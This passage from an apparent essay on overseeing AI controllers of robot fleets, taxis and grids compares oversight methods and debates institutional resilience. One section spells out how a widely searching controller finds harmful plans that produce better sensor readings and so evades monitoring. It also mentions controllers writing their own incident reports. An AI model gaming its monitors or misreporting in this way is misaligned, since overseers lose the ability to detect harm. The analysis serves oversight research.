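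| Built-in limits and fallback stops | Work: each machine has its own | Work: they don't depend on finding failures | Work for dangers that engineers can define | Work if the controller can't change them |

The entries are judgements, since nobody has tested all seven methods against all four changes. The entries for spot checks depend on what the reviewers are looking for. Reviewers may not be able to tell whether a route for 1,000 robots is efficient, but they can still see that a robot hit a shelf.

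Limits remain the most effective form of oversight as controllers become more capable, because they don't require anyone to understand the controller's decisions. A runtime monitor that brakes a robot before it reaches the edge of its permitted square works the same way whether the main controller is a simple rule or a large neural network. But the monitor prevents only the harm it was built to prevent. A more capable controller may find a harmful plan that stays within every limit, such as charging half of the batteries from the other half.

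Requests for help, which are central to driverless taxis today, lose the most value as controllers improve, because people will less often have a better answer than the car. People will still have an advantage when they know something the car can't detect, for instance that the police are about to close a bridge.

### Whether present methods are enough

Researchers disagree about how far ordinary engineering and institutions can manage these problems. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's capabilities will. They want a broad set of defences, and making the AI itself behave well is only one of them. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to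 become central.

Their post gives resistance to self-driving cars as an example of protecting the status quo at the expense of progress, but it isn't about overseeing fleets. Their argument is strong when applied to fleets. A controller can't put 16,000 more cars on the road by itself. The company has to buy the cars, hire people to recover them and obtain permits, and a regulator can intervene along the way. California barred Waymo from its freeways without first having to work out how the software had misread the cones. A cap on a battery's output protects the local line however capable the controller is. Even if all these safeguards fail, a city with spare recovery teams and a grid with spare reserves can absorb a good deal of disruption.

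The opposing view is that oversight through sensors fails once a controller can anticipate it. The best argument for this assumes only that the controller searches widely for plans with good readings, not that it is malicious. Suppose one possible plan in a billion does harm but produces better readings than any plan whose readings are accurate. A controller that compares 1,000 plans has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding one. A controller that compares ten billion will find about ten and rank them highest. An extra sensor that exposes 99% of the misleading plans cuts the expected number to 0.1, but a controller that searches 100 times as many plans would again find about ten.

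The numbers are invented, and real planners don't pick plans at random, but a planner that searches better finds more cases where the readings don't match reality. Institutions don't fully solve this, because a regulator can't suspend a permit over harm that nobody has noticed.

Some evidence suggests that oversight is falling behind, though it doesn't come from fleets. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many properties that let people monitor language-model agents are weakening, some faster than they expected. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, also want more resilience, but they warn that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. If they are right, organisations may not slow AI down as much as Kapoor and colleagues expect.

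Much of the disagreement is about whether harm will show up somewhere the controller can't influence, and early enough for people to respond. Harm from today's taxis often does. A Waymo car can't control the camera on a school bus, and people notice when a car blocks an ambulance. Kapoor and colleagues' position therefore seems the better guide to taxis and warehouse robots as operators run them now.

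Operators would have less to guide them if they also let the controller manage the sensors, write the incident reports and update its own software. Each change would save money but remove a check that currently works. Even without these changes, the power grid leaves less room for error. The Iberian blackout developed in 22 seconds, so limits on a grid have to be in place before the controller makes a mistake.
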